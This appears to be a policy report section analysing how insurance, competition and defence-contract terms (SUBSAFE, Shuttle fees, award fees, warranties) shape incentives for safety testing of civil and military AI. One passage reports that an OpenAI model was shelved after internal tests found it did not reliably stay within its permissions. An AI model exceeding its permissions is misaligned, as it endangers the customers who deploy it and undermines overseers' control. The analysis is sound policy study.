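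Insurers could encourage AI safety by charging less to cover safer products, as they do for buildings. Tomei, Jain and Franklin (2025), in *AI Governance through Markets*, note that owners of commercial property have fitted new roofs to get lower premiums. But CNAS reports that some large insurers have started to exclude AI from their general liability policies because they cannot work out the risk. When AI is excluded, the customer bears the loss and the developer cannot earn a discount by making its product safer.

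Tomei and colleagues express the value of reducing uncertainty in a formula from finance:

risk-adjusted value = expected return − *λ* × *σ*

Here *σ* is the standard deviation of the return, a measure of its uncertainty, and *λ* is how strongly the buyer dislikes uncertainty. Suppose a hospital expects a chatbot to save it $5 million, with a standard deviation of $8 million, and its *λ* is 0.5. The chatbot is worth $5 million − 0.5 × $8 million = $1 million to the hospital. If an independent audit cut the standard deviation to $4 million, the chatbot would be worth $3 million, so the hospital would pay up to $2 million more for it. The developer could then recover the cost of its safety work, but only if the hospital trusted the auditor.

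Tomei and colleagues list audits, insurance, purchasing standards and investors' checks as ways for markets to govern AI. They illustrate this idea with examples but do not test it, and in two of the examples the response came only after a public failure. Zoom hired outside auditors and improved its encryption after critics exposed its weak security, and BP lost $105 billion in market value after the Deepwater Horizon oil spill. They do not claim that markets alone can protect society.

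The case Tomei and colleagues make for purchasing standards is strongest for large buyers, military or civil. The US military can impose security and reliability rules on its suppliers because it spends so much, and Walmart and Apple do something similar with theirs. A million people who each pay $20 a month for a chatbot may together spend as much as a big company, but they cannot write a test into a contract, as a single government buyer can if it chooses. They also note that small firms may be unable to afford to meet strict standards.

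### Harm to people who are not customers

The hospital's formula counts only its own gains and losses, so if the chatbot leaks a patient's records, the patient's distress matters only as far as it costs the hospital money. Customers therefore give firms little reason to protect other people, including those outside a driverless car, who are often the most at risk from it.

American drivers must stop for a school bus that is letting children on or off, but the school district in Austin recorded 19 violations by Waymo's cars. In one, a car stopped briefly, then drove on while a pupil was crossing. Waymo recalled its cars in December 2025 to change the software. On 9 November 2026 NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the change had worked, because most of the incidents it knew of had happened after Waymo said it had finished the update. The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles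 over school bus safety violations* quotes Waymo as saying that it has greatly improved its cars' behaviour around buses and received no citations since March.

Waymo's passengers had little reason to complain, since the cars took them where they wanted to go. The pressure on the company came from the school district and the regulator. The civil system has an advantage over the military one here because the children's representatives could count the violations, name the company and complain to an authority that wasn't buying anything from it. People near a military drone usually can't do any of this.

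The advantage is smaller for language models. When a car injures someone, the place is known and the car has a company's name on it. If criminals use a chatbot to write software for a cyberattack, the victim may never learn which model they used. Since January 2026, California has required the largest developers to report certain critical incidents to the state, but not ordinary failures, and there is no public list of those like NHTSA's. For this sort of harm, *d* may be as low for a civil AI firm as for a military one.

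### Laboratories in competition

Customers who can switch suppliers may leave a laboratory because it is slow as well as because it is unsafe. Suppose a laboratory earns $30 billion a year, and a three-month pause for safety work would lose it 5 per cent of a year's revenue to rivals, or $1.5 billion. If the pause cut the chance of a disaster by 3 percentage points, the laboratory would gain financially only if the disaster would cost it more than $50 billion. A disaster could easily cost society more than that, but a firm cannot lose more than it owns. If every laboratory paused together, customers would have nowhere else to go, and the pause would cost each laboratory much less.

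Anthropic's change of policy in February 2026 fits this reasoning. The company had pledged to pause development of a model if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reports that Anthropic's new Responsible Scaling Policy dropped that pledge, and that the company would no longer pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors. The policy instead relies on published safety plans and risk reports. The argument for the change is that if a careful laboratory stops alone, less careful ones take the lead. That may be right, but it also means the laboratory is least likely to pause when competition is closest.

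The new policy took effect on 24 February, the day Hegseth gave Amodei his ultimatum about military use. No public evidence connects the two, and Anthropic loosened its rules on development safety but refused in the same week to give up its limits on use. Anthropic earns most of its revenue from businesses, the customers CNAS expects to care most about safety. Those customers can see whether Claude makes mistakes in their own work, but they have little way to judge how cautiously Anthropic trains the next model.

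Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported on 28 September 2026 that OpenAI had shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, a new version of its main model planned for October. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within its permissions. OpenAI shelved the release even though its rivals bring out new models every few weeks.

The decision is good evidence that a laboratory will sometimes accept a delay, but weaker evidence of why. A model that exceeds its permissions endangers the customers who install it, so OpenAI had an ordinary commercial reason to hold it back. It could also keep selling the existing version, so the delay cost less than pausing all its work would have. Shelving a release does not by itself stop a company from using the model internally, where, as CNAS warns, outsiders are least likely to notice a problem.

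Both laboratories have signed agreements with the Pentagon, so neither is a civil-only firm. Even the robotaxi firms have corporate ties to the defence business. Alphabet also owns Google, which does defence work, and General Motors sells vehicles to the US Army through a subsidiary, GM Defense. Few large AI firms offer a purely civil comparison, so these cases mostly compare products sold in different markets by firms with some stake in both.

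### The same test in three firms

Suppose three firms of equal size sell versions of the same navigation system, one only to armed forces, one only to civil customers and one to both. Each could run an unplanned $10 million test that cuts the risk of a serious failure from 5 to 2 per cent. Half of military failures come to light, and a failure costs the defence-only firm $200 million. Nine in ten civil failures come to light, and a failure costs the civil-only firm $400 million, because it brings lawsuits and perhaps a ban as well as lost sales. The firm that sells to both does half its business in each market, so it stands to lose $100 million from military customers and $200 million from civil ones. The test covers code that its two versions share.

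The civil-only firm runs the test, but by a narrow margin. It would skip the test if delay cost it another $1 million, or if the chance of its failures being detected fell from 90 to 80 per cent. A chatbot maker whose failures came to light only half the time would save only $6 million by testing and would skip it. The firm in both markets runs the test only if it can charge half the cost to an incentive contract under which it bears 20 per cent of that half. On the commercial terms that Palantir and the laboratories mostly have, testing would cost it the full $10 million, so it would skip the test.

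| Firm | How it pays for the test | Cost share (*s*) | Cost to the firm | Expected loss the firm avoids | Does the firm gain by testing? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defence only | Fixed price | 1 | $10 million | $3 million | No |
| Defence only | Incentive contract | 0.2 | $2 million | $3 million | Yes |
| Both markets | Commercial terms throughout | 1 | $10 million | $6.9 million | No |
| Both markets | Half charged to an incentive contract | 0.6 | $6 million | $6.9 million | Yes |
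| Civil only | Its own money | 1 | $10 million | $10.8 million | Yes |

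## Contract terms that reward safety and their record

In the earlier illustration, a firm that sells navigation systems only to armed forces, at a fixed price, would skip the $10 million test because it would save the firm only $3 million. A buyer that wants the test anyway can require it, pay for it or offer a bonus for safety. The US government has tried all three approaches across its submarine, spacecraft and conventional weapons programmes. None of these programmes bought AI, so they are only indirect evidence of how similar terms would work for AI.

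### Submarines that cannot sail without proof

On 10 April 1963 the nuclear submarine Thresher sank during a deep test dive off the north-eastern United States, killing all 129 people on board. The Navy never established the exact cause. In the most likely account, given in *Statement of Rear Admiral Paul E. Sullivan* (Sullivan, 2003), a pipe joint failed and flooded the engine room. Salt water then short-circuited electrical equipment, the reactor shut down, and ice blocked the air system that should have emptied the ballast tanks and brought the submarine up.

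During Thresher's last maintenance period, shipyard inspectors tried a new ultrasonic technique on 145 of its roughly 3,000 brazed joints, on the condition that this did not delay the vessel. They found 14 per cent of them substandard. If the other joints were similar, the submarine had more than 400 bad joints.

Within two months the Navy had created a programme called SUBSAFE. It covers only a submarine's ability to keep water out and to recover from a flood. Other programmes cover fire, weapons and reactors. The Navy writes SUBSAFE's requirements into its design and construction contracts. A new submarine needs a certificate before its sea trials and another review before officials allow unrestricted service.

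Certification covers design, materials, fabrication and testing, and depends on recorded evidence. Workers sign forms for each weld, inspection and pressure test, and the Navy keeps the records for the life of the submarine. Sullivan, then the admiral in charge of the programme's technical requirements, told Congress that without these records there is no basis for a certificate, "no matter who did the work or how well it was done". Whenever someone later opens a certified part, the people who authorise, do and test the work must sign for it again.

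The programme manager shares the decision to certify with a technical office and a safety office. The manager is responsible for cost and schedule, the technical office sets the standards and approves any exceptions, and the safety office audits the shipyards. Any of the three can halt certification over an unresolved problem, so a manager who is running late cannot waive a weld test. The Pentagon's Barrier Removal Board, by contrast, exists partly to waive tests that slow a project down.

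This arrangement changes what *d* measures. In the earlier examples, the firm risked only that somebody would notice a failure. Under SUBSAFE, it also risks that an auditor will notice a missing record, which can happen without any accident. Suppose an auditor has a 90 per cent chance of noticing that the navigation firm skipped its $10 million test, and the firm would then have to run the test anyway and lose another $5 million through delay. Skipping the test would cost $13.5 million on average, so the firm would do better to run it at the start.

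### SUBSAFE's record

The Navy lost 16 submarines outside combat between 1915 and 1963, or one every three years. In the next 40 years it lost one, Scorpion, which sank in 1968 with 99 men on board. Scorpion was not SUBSAFE-certified, and Sullivan said the evidence pointed to a cause the programme would not have addressed. No certified submarine had been lost when he testified in 2003, and none appears to have been lost since.

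SUBSAFE probably deserves only part of the credit for the fall in submarine losses. Most of the 16 earlier losses came before or during the Second World War, when submarines were smaller and cruder, so losses would have become rarer even without it. Still, Thresher was the most advanced submarine of its day, and the inquiries found deficient specifications, shipbuilding, maintenance and operating procedures, which SUBSAFE dealt with directly.

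The programme has also weakened at times. In the mid-1980s, audits and a series of component failures led the Navy to order a wider review, which found complacency "fostered by past success" and staff who had begun to treat standards as goals. The Navy set up the independent safety office in 1985, more than 20 years after the programme began. The loss of the space shuttle Challenger in January 1986 made the review more urgent.

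The Department of War Inspector General's more recent *Evaluation of the U.S. Navy's Submarine Safety Quality Assurance Maintenance* (2026) covers three attack submarines. In June 2023, auditors from one submarine's own squadron rated its SUBSAFE work below standard and listed six deficiencies, two of them serious enough to affect its certificate. The crew dealt with all six within the deadlines. In 2024 and 2025, Navy headquarters made 15 recommendations to the office that manages attack submarines, and 14 were closed by April 2026. The inspector general judged the oversight effective. These findings are good evidence that auditors report problems and that the Navy acts on them, but weaker evidence about the quality of the repairs, because the evaluators read only four maintenance files.

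The Navy has not published the programme's total cost, but DVIDS's *NNSY Auditors Answer the Call to Support the Corporate Special Emphasis Programs* gives one indication. It reports that auditors from one Virginia shipyard gave 59 weeks of support to 17 certification audits, or about three and a half weeks per audit. This does not include the inspections and record-keeping that the audits check.

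### Why SUBSAFE is hard to copy for AI

SUBSAFE can accommodate some new technology. Sullivan said that the Navy adapted the programme to its Seawolf and Virginia classes, which steer by computer, without relaxing its requirements. But a weld record is useful because engineers know which welding procedures produce sound joints, and no comparable procedure reliably produces a sound neural network. A signed record of a model's training data and tests would show what the developer did, but not whether the model can distinguish a bus from a tank in snow.

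Updates are a bigger difficulty. When a fitter replaces a valve on a submarine, the Navy needs to recheck only the parts that the work affected. Retraining a model can change its answer to any question, so each new version would need a full certification. If a laboratory released a new version every three months and certification also took three months, it would replace each model just as the certificate arrived.

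A buyer could instead certify the parts that limit what a model can do, such as a switch that stops a drone from firing outside a marked area. Engineers know how to inspect a switch, and it rarely changes. This would prevent some harm even when the model was wrong, though it would do little for software that only advises officers. Buyers could also copy the separation of powers by having a technical office that does not answer to the programme manager, which could refuse an untested update as easily as an untested weld.

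### Saving money on the Space Shuttle

NASA tried to get both safety and savings from one contract. In the mid-1990s it was running the Space Shuttle through 86 contracts with 56 firms while its budget shrank. According to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Why The Accident Occurred* (2003), an advisory committee led by Christopher Kraft, a veteran of early space flight, called the Shuttle "mature and reliable" in 1995. The committee recommended a single main contractor and considerably less NASA oversight.

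NASA's own safety panel replied that the word "mature" suggested complacency. José Garcia, a senior engineer at the Kennedy Space Center, wrote to President Clinton that the plan threatened NASA's practice of having a government team check the contractor's engineers. He admitted that this was expensive but called it the most important reason for the Shuttle's success.

NASA nevertheless hired United Space Alliance, a joint venture of Lockheed Martin and Rockwell, without competition. The contract began in October 1996 and was worth about $12.8 billion through 2004. Boeing took over Rockwell's half of the venture in December 1996. NASA still reimbursed the venture's costs, but SpaceRef's *NASA finalizes contract with United Space Alliance* shows that NASA also paid award, incentive and performance fees.

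Before it could earn any performance fee, the venture had to pass a series of safety "gates", or minimum conditions. It also kept 35 per cent of any savings (*s* = 0.35), and NASA kept the rest. Dropping a $10 million inspection would therefore gain the venture $3.5 million. If missing a gate would cost it a $50 million fee, dropping the inspection would still be profitable unless it raised the chance of missing the gate by more than 7 percentage points. The gates could therefore deter careless work that quickly showed up in the measurements, but they gave little protection against a small rise in the risk of a rare disaster.

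The contract probably also lowered *d*, because it moved many inspections from NASA staff to the venture, which now profited from spending less. NASA could still audit the work and decide whether to launch, but the number of NASA employees on the Shuttle programme fell from 3,781 in 1993 to 1,718 in 2002. More than half of that fall came before the contract took effect, so the cut had more to do with NASA's budget than with the contract.

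Supporters had predicted savings of $500 million to $1 billion a year by the early 2000s. By one estimate, the contract saved a little over $1 billion in total in its first six years. Savings fell short partly because NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center refused to hand over its contracts for the engines, boosters and fuel tank.

### What the Columbia investigators concluded

On 1 February 2003 the shuttle Columbia broke up on its way back to Earth, killing its crew of seven. A piece of foam from the fuel tank had damaged a wing at launch. The investigation board described NASA's safety programme as "largely silent and ineffective" and concluded that the agency's culture "had as much to do with this accident as the foam". It traced that culture partly to a decade in which NASA cut the shuttle's workforce and outsourced responsibilities, including safety oversight, while trying to keep up its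 launch schedule.

The board treated the contract as one part of this upheaval. The foam came from a tank that Marshall still managed under a separate contract, so the venture's share of savings cannot explain why the foam fell off. The case is better evidence that buyers can lose the ability to check suppliers than that cost-saving fees cause accidents.

According to NASA, the board wanted a technical authority with complete control over specifications and any waivers, and a separate organisation to oversee safety. Both resemble the Navy's arrangements. About six weeks before the accident, staff comparing the two systems had already proposed that the agency try the Navy's model for checking compliance (NASA, 2002).

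United Space Alliance kept its follow-on work after the accident. NASA extended the contract by two years for $3.6 billion, including work to return the Shuttle to flight, according to SpaceRef's *NASA Exercises $3.6 Billion Option on Space Flight Operations Contract*. Via Satellite's *NASA Gives Boeing-Lockheed Firm $1.1 Billion Shuttle Contract* (2006) reports a further award meant to run until 2010. The venture had not made the tank, so NASA had some justification for keeping it. But NASA had no other firm ready to run the Shuttle, so the venture might have lost few orders even after a failure it had caused.

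The staff of the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board warned that contract changes meant to make nuclear weapons sites more efficient could also make a rare, severe accident more likely. Managers may not notice the added risk for decades, although they see the savings every year.

### Bonuses that firms received anyway

An award fee is extra profit that a panel of officials grants after judging a contractor's work. It seems well suited to safety because the panel can consider qualities that nobody could measure in advance. GAO's *Defense Acquisitions* (2005) examined a sample of 93 Pentagon contracts to see whether award and incentive fees worked.

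GAO estimated that the Pentagon had paid about $8 billion in award fees regardless of results. The panels that judged firms for these fees often used criteria with little connection to cost, schedule or the weapon's performance. They paid much of the fee for work rated only "satisfactory" and gave firms another chance to earn money they had missed. The Pentagon believed that the fees improved performance but had collected no data to check.

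Congress cut one year's budget for the Joint Strike Fighter by almost $65 million because officials had carried unpaid fees over into later periods, according to GAO's *Using Award and Incentive Fees Appropriately*. Federal purchasing rules banned such carryovers in 2009.

Even a large safety bonus can be useless if the panel awarding it is too generous. Suppose the Pentagon offers the navigation firm a $10 million award fee for careful testing, and the firm needs at least $7 million more to justify its $10 million test. If the panel pays the full fee to a firm that tests and 90 per cent of it to one that does not, testing earns the firm only $1 million extra. The panel would have to withhold more than 70 per cent of the fee from a firm that did not test, which officials may be reluctant to do if they have to keep working with that firm for years.

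### The profit bonus for new technology

In December 2000 the Pentagon began to reward innovation through the profit guidelines its officials use to negotiate contracts without competition. If a firm proposed significant new technology, an official could now allow 6 to 10 per cent for the part of profit that reflects technical risk, instead of the usual 2 to 6 per cent. When officials recalculated a sample contract for GAO's *Contract Management* (2001), the profit rose from $8.5 million to $9.6 million for the same work.

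The definition of innovation was so broad that it could cover almost any weapon better than the one it replaced. Officials at two Army offices thought every weapon their command bought would qualify. Two Air Force offices would have refused the bonus for an upgrade that used advanced technology from other products, while an Army office would have granted it for much the same thing. GAO warned that the Pentagon might pay more for innovation it was already getting.

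The bonus also missed most of the research it was meant to encourage. The guidelines do not apply when firms compete, as they usually do for early research. GAO's figures for fiscal 2000 suggest that the guidelines covered about $0.5 billion of early-stage contracts, where innovation was high, and $32 billion of production contracts, where it was much lower. The Pentagon agreed to review the definition after a year. Because GAO reported before the rule was in wide use, its study shows weaknesses in the design but does not measure the results.

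A bonus for safe AI could fail in the same ways. If "safe" meant safer than the previous system, nearly every firm would qualify. Officials would grant the higher profit when they agreed the price, before any testing, so a firm on a fixed-price contract could take the bonus and skip the tests. The guidelines do not apply to Maven licences or the laboratories' prototype agreements, so the bonus would mostly go to traditional arms makers.

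Paying a bonus after a period without failures would avoid some of these problems, but serious failures are too rare for the bonus to have much effect. The navigation firm's test cuts the risk of failure by 3 percentage points, but only half of military failures are discovered, so the test raises the firm's chance of earning the bonus by 1.5 points. The bonus would have to be about $467 million to make up the missing $7 million, whereas the buyer could pay for the test directly for $10 million.

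### Terms proposed for military AI

Better detection or a higher private loss may not be enough alone. If independent evaluators raised the chance of detecting the navigation firm's failures from 50 to 90 per cent, the test would save the firm $5.4 million, which is less than the test costs. If detection stayed at 50 per cent but a warranty added $200 million to the firm's loss from a failure, the test would save $6 million, which is also too little. With both changes, the test would save $10.8 million and the firm would run it.

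The table lists six contract terms that could change these numbers. For each, it gives a proposal or earlier use and the closest example from 2025 or 2026.

| Term | What it changes | Who proposes it or has used it | Closest 2025 or 2026 contract or law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paid independent evaluation | *d*, and *s* if the buyer pays | Tomei and colleagues propose audits for AI in general | OpenAI's February 2026 agreement has a testing section, but the government blacked it out |
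| Access to training and test data | *d* | Toh and Gledhill propose access to the data needed for testing | The four laboratories' 2025 agreements give the Pentagon access to models; any right to training data is unclear |
| Incident reporting | *d* | The General Services Administration proposed it for security incidents | California has required it for certain critical incidents since January 2026 |
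| Warranties | *V* | Congress once required them for major weapons | The EU's new product liability rules have a similar effect |
| Payment on field performance | *V*, and *d* if somebody measures the results | NASA paid the Shuttle venture partly on performance | Some prototype agreements pay for milestones, usually before field use |
| Protected testing budgets | *s* | Congress, for the Pentagon's own testers | The 2026 defence act requires the Pentagon to request enough money for its operational test office |

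An independent evaluator who hopes for more work from the firm may be lenient, so the buyer should choose and pay the evaluator. Few people have both the technical skill and the security clearance to do this work. Keeping an audit secret also removes a benefit that Tomei and colleagues describe, the effect of published results on a firm's reputation. Toh and Ayoub point out that industry leaders are gaining influence over how the Pentagon tests and oversees products in which they have a financial stake.

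Firms have good reasons to resist handing over training data, which may contain trade secrets or other customers' records. The Pentagon would also need many skilled people to make sense of it. A narrower right to see the firm's test results and run the government's own tests on each new version would burden the firm less, and would probably uncover more of the faults that matter to soldiers.

A duty to report incidents can leave firms worse off for being honest, as the navigation firm's choice about its defect showed. The duty would work better if the buyer promised leniency for prompt reports and the contract required the firm to monitor its system in use.

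Warranties have worked poorly in US weapons buying. Congress made them compulsory for major weapons in the 1980s and dropped the rule in 1997, after GAO found that the military was paying far more for them than it got back. Standard US terms for commercial products include a promise that the product is fit for its stated purpose, but usually excuse the seller from paying for the wider losses a defect causes. Tomei and colleagues note that some AI suppliers have offered customers unlimited indemnities (promises to cover their losses) to keep up sales. Large firms will evidently accept this risk if a customer insists, but a start-up with a year's cash could not honour such a promise.

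Paying a supplier by field performance holds it responsible for things it cannot control. If the maker of the Excalibur shell had been paid this way, it would have lost most of its bonus within six weeks of Russia starting to jam the shell in Ukraine. Mistaken strikes are also hard to count, and according to Toh and Ayoub the Pentagon has sharply cut its work assessing the risk of harm to civilians.

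A protected testing budget would be enough on its own to change the navigation firm's decision, because the firm would pay nothing for the tests and still save $3 million. The budget needs protection because money can be moved to other programmes. In 1997 alone, NASA transferred $190 million from the Shuttle's budget to the International Space Station, when the Shuttle's operating costs were under pressure. Protected money can invite waste, since a firm that is paid for every test has no reason to choose the useful ones. The buyer can reduce this problem by specifying the tests or by giving the money to outside evaluators.

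Any extra clause may also put companies off. Bowne (2023) surveyed and interviewed decision-makers at AI firms for *Attracting Commercial Artificial Intelligence Firms to Support National Security through Collaborative Contracts*. They generally saw the Pentagon as an attractive customer but its contract rules as a serious obstacle, and preferred terms that they could negotiate quickly and revise as the work went on. These findings count more against requiring the same clause in every AI contract than against paying for tests. Prototype agreements already let the two sides negotiate milestones, and one milestone could be a test in snow, with its own price and an evaluator chosen by the buyer.
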